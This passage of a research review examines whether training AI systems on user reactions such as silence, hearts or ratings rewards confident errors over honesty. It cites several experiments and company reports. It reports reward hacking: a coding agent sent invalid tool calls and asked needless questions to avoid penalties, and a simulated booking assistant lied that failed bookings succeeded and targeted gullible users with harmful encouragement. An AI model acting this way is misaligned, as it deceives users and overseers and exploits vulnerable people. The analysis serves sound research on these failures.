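The formula also uses a single detection rate, but users notice some errors far more often than others. A programmer who runs a faulty script may see it crash within seconds, while someone who asks about medieval trade routes may never learn that the answer was wrong. With f = g = 0.3, correcting an error that 80% of users would notice raises the expected reward for that answer by 0.32, while correcting one that 5% would notice raises it by 0.02. The incentive to be accurate is therefore weakest where users are least able to notice errors and so depend most on the assistant.

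The four quantities also don't change one at a time in practice. A long, fluent explanation may lower f by answering further questions in advance, and also lower d by making a mistake more convincing.

Detection may also fall as assistants improve. If a better model stops making the obvious mistakes first, the remaining ones will be harder to spot, though this is an inference, not a measured result. If accuracy in the worked example rises from 80% to 90% while d falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the score is 0.696, and eliminating every remaining error would add only 0.004.

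### An experiment with right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how follow-up questions depend on whether an answer is right. They asked 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions each, all with two possible answers, such as whether a cockroach or a moon jellyfish went to space first. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half included an explanation, and half included three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once.

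Participants gave their own answer to the question, then either wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask Theta or ticked a box to say they were satisfied and would not ask one. Ticking the box is close to what a no-follow-up signal records.

| What came with the answer | Follow-ups to right answers | Follow-ups to wrong answers | Advantage of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.4% | 65.3% | −6.1 points |
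| Explanation only | 28.2% | 27.6% | −0.6 points |
| Sources only | 34.4% | 47.1% | 12.7 points |
| Explanation and sources | 12.7% | 25.6% | 12.9 points |

The last column shows how much more often participants were content to ask nothing when the answer was right. Without sources, right answers had no advantage over wrong ones on this measure. Bare answers even drew somewhat more follow-ups when they were right, though Kim and colleagues do not report this difference as significant. A system rewarded for the absence of follow-ups would have learned nothing useful about accuracy from these reactions.

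An assistant rewarded when users don't follow up would have learned to add explanations. When answers had no sources, adding an explanation cut follow-ups to wrong answers by 38 points, but participants did not become better informed. The share who chose the right answer was 21.8% after a wrong answer without an explanation and 17.2% after a wrong answer with one.

In the same experiment, explanations also helped people accept right answers, raising the share who chose correctly from 67.2% to 78.2%. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern when people judged whether claims were true. With a correct explanation from ChatGPT, people were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for people who had no help with the same claims. With an incorrect explanation, they were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% without help.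 Explanations can therefore help users on average and still make errors harder to detect, and a reward for silence reinforces both effects.

Sources gave people a way to find out that Theta was wrong. When Theta answered incorrectly, participants who opened at least one source still chose correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. People who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. But many participants wrote that they rejected Theta's answer because a source contradicted it.

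Even when an answer came with sources, silence was only weak evidence that it was right. Half of Theta's answers were right, so any given answer started with a 50% chance of being right. If the participant asked no follow-up question, that chance rose to 55% for answers with sources only and to 54% for answers with both sources and an explanation. It stayed at 50% for answers with only an explanation and fell to 45% for answers with neither.

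Whether participants had anything to ask depended more on an answer's format than on its accuracy. When a wrong answer came with an explanation and sources, 74.4% of participants had nothing to ask. That share was higher than for right answers in any format except the one with both an explanation and sources.

### How the model fits the experiment

An appendix by Kim and colleagues makes it possible to check parts of the model. Participants who agreed with Theta wrote a follow-up 33.4% of the time, and this rate was the same whether Theta was right or wrong. This supports the assumption that people treat an error they haven't noticed like a right answer, and it puts f at about 0.33. Participants who disagreed with a wrong answer wrote a follow-up 67.5% of the time. The other 32.5% of the time they didn't, so g was also about 0.33. The reward favors accuracy when f and g add up to less than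 1, and here their sum is well below that.

But accuracy did not increase the reward for answers without sources. False alarms, in which people suspect a correct answer, may explain this. Disagreement with Theta is only a rough measure of suspicion, because people sometimes disagree when they are guessing.

| What came with the answer | Disagreed with right answers | Disagreed with wrong answers |
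|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8% | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Sources only | 26.6% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 20.1% | 23.1% |

Participants disagreed with right answers more often than wrong ones when there were no sources, and less often when there were. From these rates, the extended formula predicts that right answers earn less reward than wrong ones without sources and more with them. It gets the direction of the difference right in all four formats but does not predict the sizes well. With sources, right answers had a larger advantage than the rates of disagreement imply, partly because participants who disagreed with a right answer wrote a follow-up only 46.5% of the time.

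Few of the follow-ups were complaints. Kim and colleagues sorted 200 of them into groups that could overlap. They found that 61% asked about related content (such as the best time of year to dive at the sunken city of Port Royal), 28.5% asked for sources or explanations, and 14.5% expressed doubt or disagreement.

Asking follow-up questions did not always lead to a better answer. In a smaller study for the same paper, 16 people answered questions with the real ChatGPT, then tried again after the researchers encouraged them to send follow-up prompts. They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases and moved from a wrong answer to a right one in the other three.

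### Limits of the experiment

The follow-ups in the main experiment were only statements of intent. Theta never replied, so participants had little to gain by writing a question, and the experiment did not show whether they would have sent it in an ordinary chat. Participants also had not chosen the initial questions, so they may have cared less about the answers than people asking their own questions.

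Kim and colleagues chose hard questions, which fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly without help. This probably explains why the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones. On ordinary questions, people would presumably suspect wrong answers more often, so correct answers might have some advantage even without sources.

The researchers prepared Theta's answers in advance with AI systems from the summer of 2024. They got the wrong answers by asking the systems to explain why a wrong answer was correct. Today's assistants would answer most such questions correctly, and their mistakes may look different, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current products. The effect of explanations is more likely to carry over because it depends on how people read an answer rather than on a particular model.

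Sources may also help less in ordinary use. Those in the experiment were real, relevant and usually accurate, which is not true of every citation an assistant gives. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants opened none of the sources, though each received four answers that included them.

### When users can check the answer

A newer experiment, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), had a more encouraging result. In it, 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant's help, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Each task had three firm requirements, which stayed on the screen. Every participant received one answer that met all three and two that each broke one. They could accept an answer unchanged, or mark the parts they wanted changed and write what they would ask the assistant.

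The assistant answered half of the participants directly. It first asked the other half two clarifying questions about their preferences.

| | Accepted right answers unchanged | Accepted wrong answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| No clarifying questions | 61% | 39% |
| Two clarifying questions | 76% | 52% |

Being right made a difference of 22 points in one group and 24 in the other, more than in any of Theta's formats. This is probably because people could detect errors by checking the answer against the list of requirements, as the researchers had told them to. When the researchers later explained each error, participants said they had noticed it in 50% of cases without clarifying questions and in 40% with them. These figures may be too high, since people can easily believe afterwards that they saw a mistake.

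The model fits these results fairly well. When participants said they had noticed the error, they named it in their request 72% of the time, so g was about 0.28. The share of right answers that people did not accept unchanged gives an f of 0.39 without clarifying questions and 0.24 with them. The model therefore predicts that people would accept 44.5% of wrong answers without clarifying questions and 56.8% with them. Both predictions are about five percentage points too high. Part of the excess may come from participants who noticed the error but asked for a different change, because the calculation counts them as silent.

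Clarifying questions raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by 13. Some of this increase reflected good service, as requests for a different option based on personal preference fell from 19% to 11%, presumably because the assistant had already asked about preferences. But participants also spent less time reading the answers, an average of 55 seconds instead of 81, and felt less need to double-check them.

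Participants were more likely to miss errors on subjects the assistant had asked about. In the smart lock task, for example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it within one. Participants accepted 60% of answers with this kind of error, compared with 43% when the error was on a subject the assistant hadn't raised. The answer visibly reflected their preference, so they may have seen less need to check the rest of that part.

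Zheng and colleagues used broken requirements because other errors were too hard to find. In a pilot study with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a factual error that contradicted the sources provided. The sample is tiny, but a detection rate of about 5% for factual errors would mean that a reward for silence does very little to correct them. The main experiment has the same weakness as the one on Theta, since the assistant never replied and the requests were only statements of intent.

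### Errors in real conversations

Logs of real chats show what users sent, but researchers have to find the errors because nobody planted them. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used language models to look for failures in 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Failures included misunderstood requests as well as false statements. The models found failures in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% contained only visible failures, and 9% contained both visible and invisible ones.

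The share of silent failures is high partly because 63% of all conversations had only one user message, and a user who never writes again can't signal that the response failed. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were silent. But the single-message conversations matter most for judging a no-follow-up reward, because it would count all of them as successes.

Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer the requests from 2,000 of the single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. This is good evidence that the answers improved, but it can't show whether the remaining errors are harder to notice, because no user read the new answers.

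How often failures are visible varies with the type of task and the user. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where people can often test an answer by running it. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), a study of about 27,000 conversations, 59% of failures were visible among the users most skilled with AI, compared with 12% among the least skilled. The comparison is partly circular, because a language model judged users' skill from the same conversations and treated passive acceptance of answers as a sign of low skill.

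Some users push back much more than others, and this difference affects a reward based on silence whatever its cause. The most skilled users had at least one failure in 64% of their conversations and the least skilled in 24%, partly because the skilled users brought harder tasks. A developer who reads silence as success would conclude that the least skilled users were served even better than these figures suggest, since they rarely objected when something went wrong. Training on their reactions would also do little to make the answers they get more accurate.

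## Are people more content with a confident wrong answer than with an admission of doubt?

An assistant that is likely to be wrong can refuse to answer, answer with a warning such as "I'm not sure", or ask for more information. Each of these leaves the user's question at least partly open. If people dislike that more than they dislike errors, training on their reactions will discourage honesty about uncertainty. Most researchers who have studied this asked people how satisfied they were rather than observing whether they left or asked again.

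### Refusals and invented answers

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 adults in the United States 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, each with one response. Some responses were correct, some were false answers that the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invent, and the rest were refusals worded "I'm unable to answer that question." Participants saw zero, two or four refusals, depending on their group. In two of the groups, each refusal came with a reason, either that the system had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. Participants rated their satisfaction with every response from 1 to 5.

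| Refusals among the 18 responses | Correct answers | Invented answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two, without a reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four, without a reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Correct answers came first in every group, so accuracy did count for something. But they beat invented answers by only 0.7 to 0.8 points, while invented answers beat refusals by 1.1 to 1.8. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on these ratings, and its answer to some question has a probability p of being right. Using the figures from the group that saw two refusals with a reason,

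expected satisfaction from answering = 3.77p + 2.99(1 − p)

This is higher than the 1.91 for a refusal at any value of p, including 0. Training an assistant only to raise these ratings would therefore never favor refusal, however unlikely the assistant was to be right. Nahar and colleagues more cautiously warn that such preferences may teach a system that guessing is rewarded more than abstaining.

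Refusing some questions also didn't lead participants to rate the system's other answers as more accurate. Average satisfaction across all 18 responses was 3.38 in the group without refusals and 3.21 in the group with two explained refusals, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. In the second group, the refusals replaced one correct answer and one invented answer. If both had replaced invented answers, the average would still have been only about 3.26, although participants would have read two fewer falsehoods than the first group.

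The low ratings need careful interpretation, partly because every question had a known answer, so the refusals withheld something the system could have provided. People who rate such a refusal at 1.2 may be right about its value. The experiment included no unanswerable questions, so it can't show whether people would rate a justified refusal higher.

Annoyance at single refusals did not spoil participants' overall impression of the system. Their final ratings of qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and of their intention to use the system, did not differ significantly between the five groups. But people with a high need for cognitive closure, meaning a strong dislike of uncertainty, rated the systems that refused 0.41 points lower than the one that never did. They were also worse than other participants at telling correct answers from invented ones, so the users who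 most dislike refusals may be among those who need them most.

### Choosing a known falsehood

Participants in this experiment rated the invented answers about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.9 for the correct ones. A score near the middle of the scale suggests doubt at most, and some participants were probably satisfied with an invented answer because they believed it.

In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) found that people usually chose a confident falsehood over an admission of doubt, even when the instructions told them which response was false. In one experiment, 71 people chose five times between two ChatGPT responses about an event too recent for the model to know about. One response admitted that the model might not know, and the other confidently gave false information. People chose the falsehood 69.6% of the time. In a second experiment, 80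 other people made the same kind of choice, then judged whether a sentence in their chosen response was true, with a 30-second wait if they were wrong. They chose the falsehood 68.25% of the time.

The admission of ignorance that people turned down was the best honest response here, not a needless refusal. Most of them also understood what they had picked, since they judged the sentence correctly after 85% of the false choices. Yet they said they valued accuracy. In the second experiment, they gave an average of 4.8 out of 5 to the statement that ChatGPT should provide only accurate information, and 1.25 to the statement that it should provide information even if it is incorrect.

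Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare this to people who intend to eat healthily and then choose junk food. A less worrying possibility is that some participants picked the response that was more interesting to read. The researchers asked them which response they preferred, about events they had no particular need to know about. Someone about to book a flight based on the answer might well choose differently.

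The other two experiments compared an ordinary ChatGPT response with a version that marked true statements in bold and struck out false ones in grey. People preferred the ordinary version 60% of the time, partly because it looked neater. This fell to 51% when they had to check a sentence afterwards. Having to check may have made people more willing to tolerate the markings, but it barely changed how often they accepted an admission of ignorance.

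The paper's statistics treat every choice as independent, although each person made five. In the worst case, if everyone chose the same way all five times, the first falsehood experiment would have only 71 independent observations instead of 355. The preference for confident falsehoods would still be too strong to attribute to chance, but chance could explain the preference for unmarked text.

The same problem undermines a result about education in the second falsehood experiment. People with a bachelor's degree chose the falsehood 76% of the time, compared with 16% for those with a graduate degree and 10% for those who had finished only high school. But at five choices per person, the graduate group contained about nine people and the high school group about two. The other three experiments found no significant link with education.

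The researchers also had ChatGPT play the participants, giving it their age, gender and level of education. In the first falsehood experiment, the simulated participants preferred the admission of ignorance 70.8% of the time, compared with 30.4% for the real participants. A developer who tested refusals only on simulated users could easily conclude that people welcome refusals.

### Satisfaction follows what people believe

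People can only mark an answer down for errors they notice. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (Łajewska, Balog and colleagues, 2024), 96 online workers each rated ten responses. One query was from someone who wanted to combine mountain hiking with visits to wineries famous for Malbec. The correct response recommended Mendoza in Argentina, while the false one recommended Penedès in Catalonia, which does not produce Malbec. Half of the responses contained errors like this, and half cited a source, though the sources for false responses did not support them.

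Workers rated how correct each response seemed and how satisfied they were with it. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.634, so perceived correctness accounts for about 40% of the variation in satisfaction. Actual correctness had no significant effect on satisfaction, so workers evidently cared about accuracy but judged it poorly.

The researchers slightly overstate their result when they conclude that users cannot recognise factual errors. Actual correctness had a statistically significant effect on perceived correctness (p = 0.014), but the effect was too weak to count as even small on the scale they used. The effect of errors also varied between queries, and the study used only ten, so a different selection might have given a different result.

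A companion study with 27 workers tested flaws that are easier to see. Some responses covered several viewpoints evenly, such as the damage Watergate did to Richard Nixon's reputation and how his reputation later recovered, while others gave only one side. Workers noticed the one-sided responses and were less satisfied with them. Readers can often tell that a text gives only one view, but they need outside knowledge to tell that it names the wrong wine region.

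Zheng and colleagues also found that people penalise errors. Their participants, who could compare each answer with a list of requirements, rated answers that broke a requirement as 0.35 points less useful on a seven-point scale. Those who later said they had noticed the specific problem left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who had only suspected that something was wrong and 92% for those who had noticed nothing. These reports were made in hindsight, but they suggest that users rarely complain when they have only a vague doubt, which may be all they have when they can't easily check the facts.

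### Answers with a warning

A hedged answer gives the user a reason to be careful with it. *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 paper, measured how much the wording matters.

According to *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". All the published shares are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. Small differences between phrases therefore mean little, but the gap between 4% and 92% is far too large to be due to chance.

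In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedging leaves people better informed. They asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI but could search the web. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For one group it never hedged, for another it began half its answers with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", and for a third it used impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but".

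| | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's not clear, but" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the system (out of 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

The first-person hedges raised people's accuracy by nine percentage points but made them less willing to use the system. One participant called it "very non-committal" and therefore hard to trust. If a developer rewarded an assistant for people's willingness to use it, training would tend to remove the hedges that had made them more accurate. Impersonal hedges did not reduce willingness to use the system, but their four-point gain in accuracy could be due to chance. Some wording may improve accuracy without reducing willingness, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

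The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether the answer was wrong, yet people still benefited. In the first-person group, when the system was wrong, participants gave the correct answer 43.6% of the time without a hedge and 52.0% with one. When the system was right, hedging lowered their accuracy only from 92.2% to 89.2%. An assistant that hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong should help people more, and might irritate them less because it would hedge less often.

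### Asking before answering

Clarifying questions also delay an answer, but people seem to like them. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants who first answered two questions about their preferences rated their satisfaction at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for those who got an answer directly. They felt the assistant understood their needs better, and few found the questions a burden. This suggests that people mind answering questions first much less than ending up without an answer.

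Zheng and colleagues also recorded what participants wanted to ask next. Participants wrote a follow-up request for 40% of answers that followed clarifying questions and 54% of those that didn't. Satisfaction was higher with clarifying questions, as a developer who treats silence as approval would expect, but participants also accepted more of the faulty answers.

### Approval in real conversations

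People in experiments rate answers to questions that someone else chose. For *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values. In some conversations, the assistant confirmed users' stories of persecution. In others, it wrote complete messages to romantic partners, which users appeared to send word for word. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

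The researchers also found that, among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The risk itself may not explain the higher ratings, because such conversations were concentrated in areas such as relationships and health, where people may give warmer ratings whatever the assistant does. Users who leave feedback may also differ from those who don't.

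The timing of the ratings matters too. The researchers describe about 50 cases in which users sent messages the assistant had drafted or coached and often regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 50 others, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and acted on them, and most expressed no regret. A thumbs-up given before the message is sent can't reflect later regret, and users who still hold a false belief have no reason to withdraw their approval.

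### What dissatisfied users do next

These results are stronger evidence about rewards based on ratings than about rewards based on silence, because participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues could not write again or leave, as dissatisfied users can. Someone who rates a refusal at 1.2 might rephrase the question, which a simple no-follow-up signal would count as a failure, or go to another website, which it would count as a success. Alexa's rule counted such exits as failures, so it comes closer to measuring satisfaction, but it also penalises every honest refusal that ends a session.

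In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants in the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged answers. Chat logs don't record these searches, so rewarding an assistant when users don't reply might fail to discourage hedges that rewarding user satisfaction would discourage, unless the hedges also led more users to ask how sure the assistant was.

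Satisfied users don't always stop writing either. In some of the most troubling conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, users kept coming back for instructions over 50 to more than 100 exchanges. A rule that treats each further message as a sign of failure would penalise these conversations, even though users' approval would count in their favour.

Whether a no-follow-up reward favours admitting ignorance over guessing depends on how many users send nothing after the admission, and none of these experiments measured that. Refusals got low ratings, so many users would probably be unhappy, but the ratings don't show how many would write again and how many would give up.

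## What did assistants learn when live user reactions were used to train them?

Meta and the coding company Cursor have both described training an assistant on the reactions of live users and then testing it on more of them. Meta rewarded the hearts that users can attach to a reply, and Cursor used a mixture of signals, partly based on the edits its agent made to users' code. Neither company rewarded the assistant when a user didn't reply. The training had unintended effects in both cases, making Meta's chatbot quicker to end conversations and leading Cursor's agent to prolong them.

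### Meta's training on hearts

Han and colleagues write that their method could use many signals, including whether a user continues the conversation or comes back the next day. They chose hearts because these were plentiful enough in total, clearly positive, and linked to users coming back. New users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These are only correlations, and people who enjoy chatting with an AI may both give more hearts and return more often.

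Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. The researchers therefore over-represented replies with hearts, which made up 100,000 of the million training examples. Each example included up to ten turns of the conversation before the reply.

The resulting reward model predicted hearts well. It scored a reply that had received a heart higher than one that had not about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained for hearts, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. But it was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

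They then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3, Meta's open model. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies, and the training procedure used the one that scored best. Some prompts were scored for hearts, some for safety, and some for helpfulness as judged by paid annotators. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three used a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In the live test, users sent each version at least a million prompts.

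| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Even the larger increase only raised hearts from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to almost 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

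The helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. Those percentages are hard to interpret, because the helpfulness model learned from pairs of replies and only the difference between two scores has a meaning. In the standard formula for such models,

chance that annotators prefer reply A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the published averages are raw scores, the aggressive version's deficit of 0.25 corresponds to annotators preferring the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, compared with 52% for the moderate version. The loss in helpfulness was therefore real, but smaller than a reader might assume from "16%".

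The reward model also penalised some valid refusals, because users seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when it should refuse. This fits the very low ratings that people gave refusals in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. Han and colleagues tried to filter such examples out of the data, found that it made little difference, and relied on the separate safety reward instead. Safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point in both trained versions.

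### How the chatbot learned to say goodbye

Users often left a heart as a friendly way to close a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one as the average message in the training data. In many of these cases, users were probably giving thanks for the whole conversation and put the heart on the goodbye because it was the last message on the screen. The reward model could learn only that hearts and farewells went together, so training rewarded farewells and made them more common.

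Both trained versions also ended their replies with a question, such as "How can I help you further?", about half as often as the baseline. In one example from Han and colleagues, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline replies with sympathy and asks what is on their mind. The reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart is almost the same, but offers a list of resources instead of the question. In another example, a user says hello, and the higher-scoring reply says it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day.

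The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed several messages of gibberish, it said goodbye after each one. This repetition was most common when a request was unclear or contained no real instruction, which is when a question would have been most useful.

The researchers saw no such repetition in the moderate version and recorded no visible reward hacking. But the share of its replies containing "bye" had nearly tripled, and about half of its closing questions had disappeared. Much of the shift towards closure had therefore happened before anyone reading sample conversations noticed an obvious problem.

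Goodbyes can't explain much of the 28% rise in hearts. If messages with "bye" get hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the total by only about 2%. Most of the rise must have come from something else, most likely tone. The trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and the biggest gains were in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The chatbot learned to end conversations even though this added very little to its hearts and helpfulness had more than twice the weight of hearts.

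Meta rewarded heart reactions rather than departures, and its chatbot learned to say goodbye only because hearts and goodbyes often came together. A conversation-ending signal would link reward to goodbyes much more directly. People usually leave after a goodbye, so a reward model trained to predict departures would presumably score goodbyes very highly. Meta did not test this. Han and colleagues also don't report how accurate the three versions were, so their results can't show whether the chatbot that said goodbye more often was also wrong more often.

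### Cursor's training on programmers' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI features, first used live user reactions to train Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor says that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that the company can train it on whether programmers accept or reject each suggestion. In 2026 the company described a similar method for Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code on its own.

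Jackson and colleagues explain that each cycle starts with billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, checks it on a set of test problems and releases it. The five-hour cycle gets improvements out early and also helps avoid training a new version on an old version's data, which could keep pushing a behaviour after it had stopped helping.

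In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Fewer complaints could also mean that more users gave up silently, but those users would probably delete the code, so the two results together make a real improvement more plausible. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable these small changes are.

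Composer also found two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding training examples that contained invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by sending an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and scoring them as failures.

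The second involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user something instead. Suppose that a good edit earns 1 point, a bad one loses 1 point, and an edit has a probability p of being good. (Cursor has not published its actual values.) Then

expected reward from editing = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The expected reward for an edit is below zero whenever the edit is more likely to be bad than good, so if asking a question brings zero reward, an agent in doubt does better to ask. Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became a disadvantage, however often Composer did it. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the trend while monitoring the agent and changed the reward.

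This habit of asking too many questions is the opposite of the one Meta's chatbot learned, and a reward for silence would have discouraged it. Such a reward never deducts points for a bad answer, but a clarifying question would earn close to nothing because it invites a reply. Any answer with a reasonable chance of getting no reply would score higher, even a doubtful one. A reward for silence could therefore teach an unsure assistant to guess, whereas Cursor's original reward could teach it to ask too much.

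Cursor's trouble with broken tool calls is also relevant to systems like Kongsilp's, which don't train on silence because it is ambiguous. Ignoring silence may still affect what an assistant learns. If complaints count against an answer, the assistant can avoid a penalty by making its bad answers less likely to draw complaints, because the developer leaves out answers that draw none.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

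Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, since every step from data collection to scoring may contain a loophole. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where it just earns a higher score. Real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

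The argument holds only if the reward truly captures what users want, a condition they state themselves. It also requires users to notice the problem. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is often long enough for faulty code to crash. But a user may never discover a wrong date in a chatbot's answer, in which case there is no bug report.

Even at Cursor, staff caught the needless questions by watching the share of responses with edits. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model that the company trained on simulated coding sessions, without users, using rewards for qualities such as correctness and brevity. During this training, the model began to leave long reasoning in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the terminal. The developers also watch for these habits and add rewards to correct them. This works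 well for habits that show up in a chart or in the code, but a gradual rise in unjustified confidence would be harder to spot unless someone was checking the answers.

### Simulated users who can be fooled

A company can't let a live assistant maximize its reward without limit, because customers would suffer the consequences. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what would happen using simulated users. They started with a small, safety-trained version of Llama 3. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the assistant on the conversations with especially good or bad feedback, collected new conversations from the updated version, and repeated this until the feedback stopped improving.

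One of the four settings resembles the problem of confident closure. A user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the tool and tends to give bad feedback if the assistant mentions the error. During training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In the model given earlier, the error detection rate was close to zero when the assistant was rewarded, because the user would not discover the lie until later.

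The assistant avoided bad feedback mainly by lying, but it also learned other ways. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Sometimes it carried on as if nothing had happened and asked for more information, much as Composer asked questions to avoid a risky edit. The same reward encouraged both false endings and needless delays, because either scored better than admitting the failure.

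In the other settings, the assistant advised people tempted by harmful behaviour, influenced undecided users' choices, or answered political questions. Before training, it behaved almost entirely well, apart from some of its advice to undecided users. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage drug use and agree with extreme political opinions when simulated users rewarded this. Results were similar with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one about three times as large.

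In another experiment in the therapy setting, only 2% of the users were "gameable", meaning that harmful responses could win their approval. The descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The assistant learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving the other 98% suitable advice. Such a change would barely affect an average over all users. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, this assistant scored no worse than the original.

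This targeting matters for a reward based on silence because users differ in how well they notice errors. An assistant that could tell from users' messages how much they knew might give careful answers to experts and merely confident ones to beginners. No one has shown this for factual accuracy, but in the therapy setting the assistant still learned to find its targets when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

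Williams and colleagues had only limited success in preventing the behaviour. They mixed conventional safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harm. It did improve the assistant's scores on the standard tests, which made it look safer than it was. They also used a second language model to remove problematic conversations before the assistant could learn from them. The booking assistant then stopped lying that bookings had succeeded, but it began discouraging users from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

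Because the researchers instructed some simulated users to reward harmful answers, the experiment can't show how many real people would do so. The researchers acknowledge that the setting with undecided users was unrealistic. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, which left little time for users to discover a lie. The experiment does show that fairly simple training methods can find and exploit favorable reactions to harmful answers if they exist. For evidence from real people, the researchers cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. Those evaluators were outside annotators, not people using an assistant for their own purposes.

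### The missing test of silence

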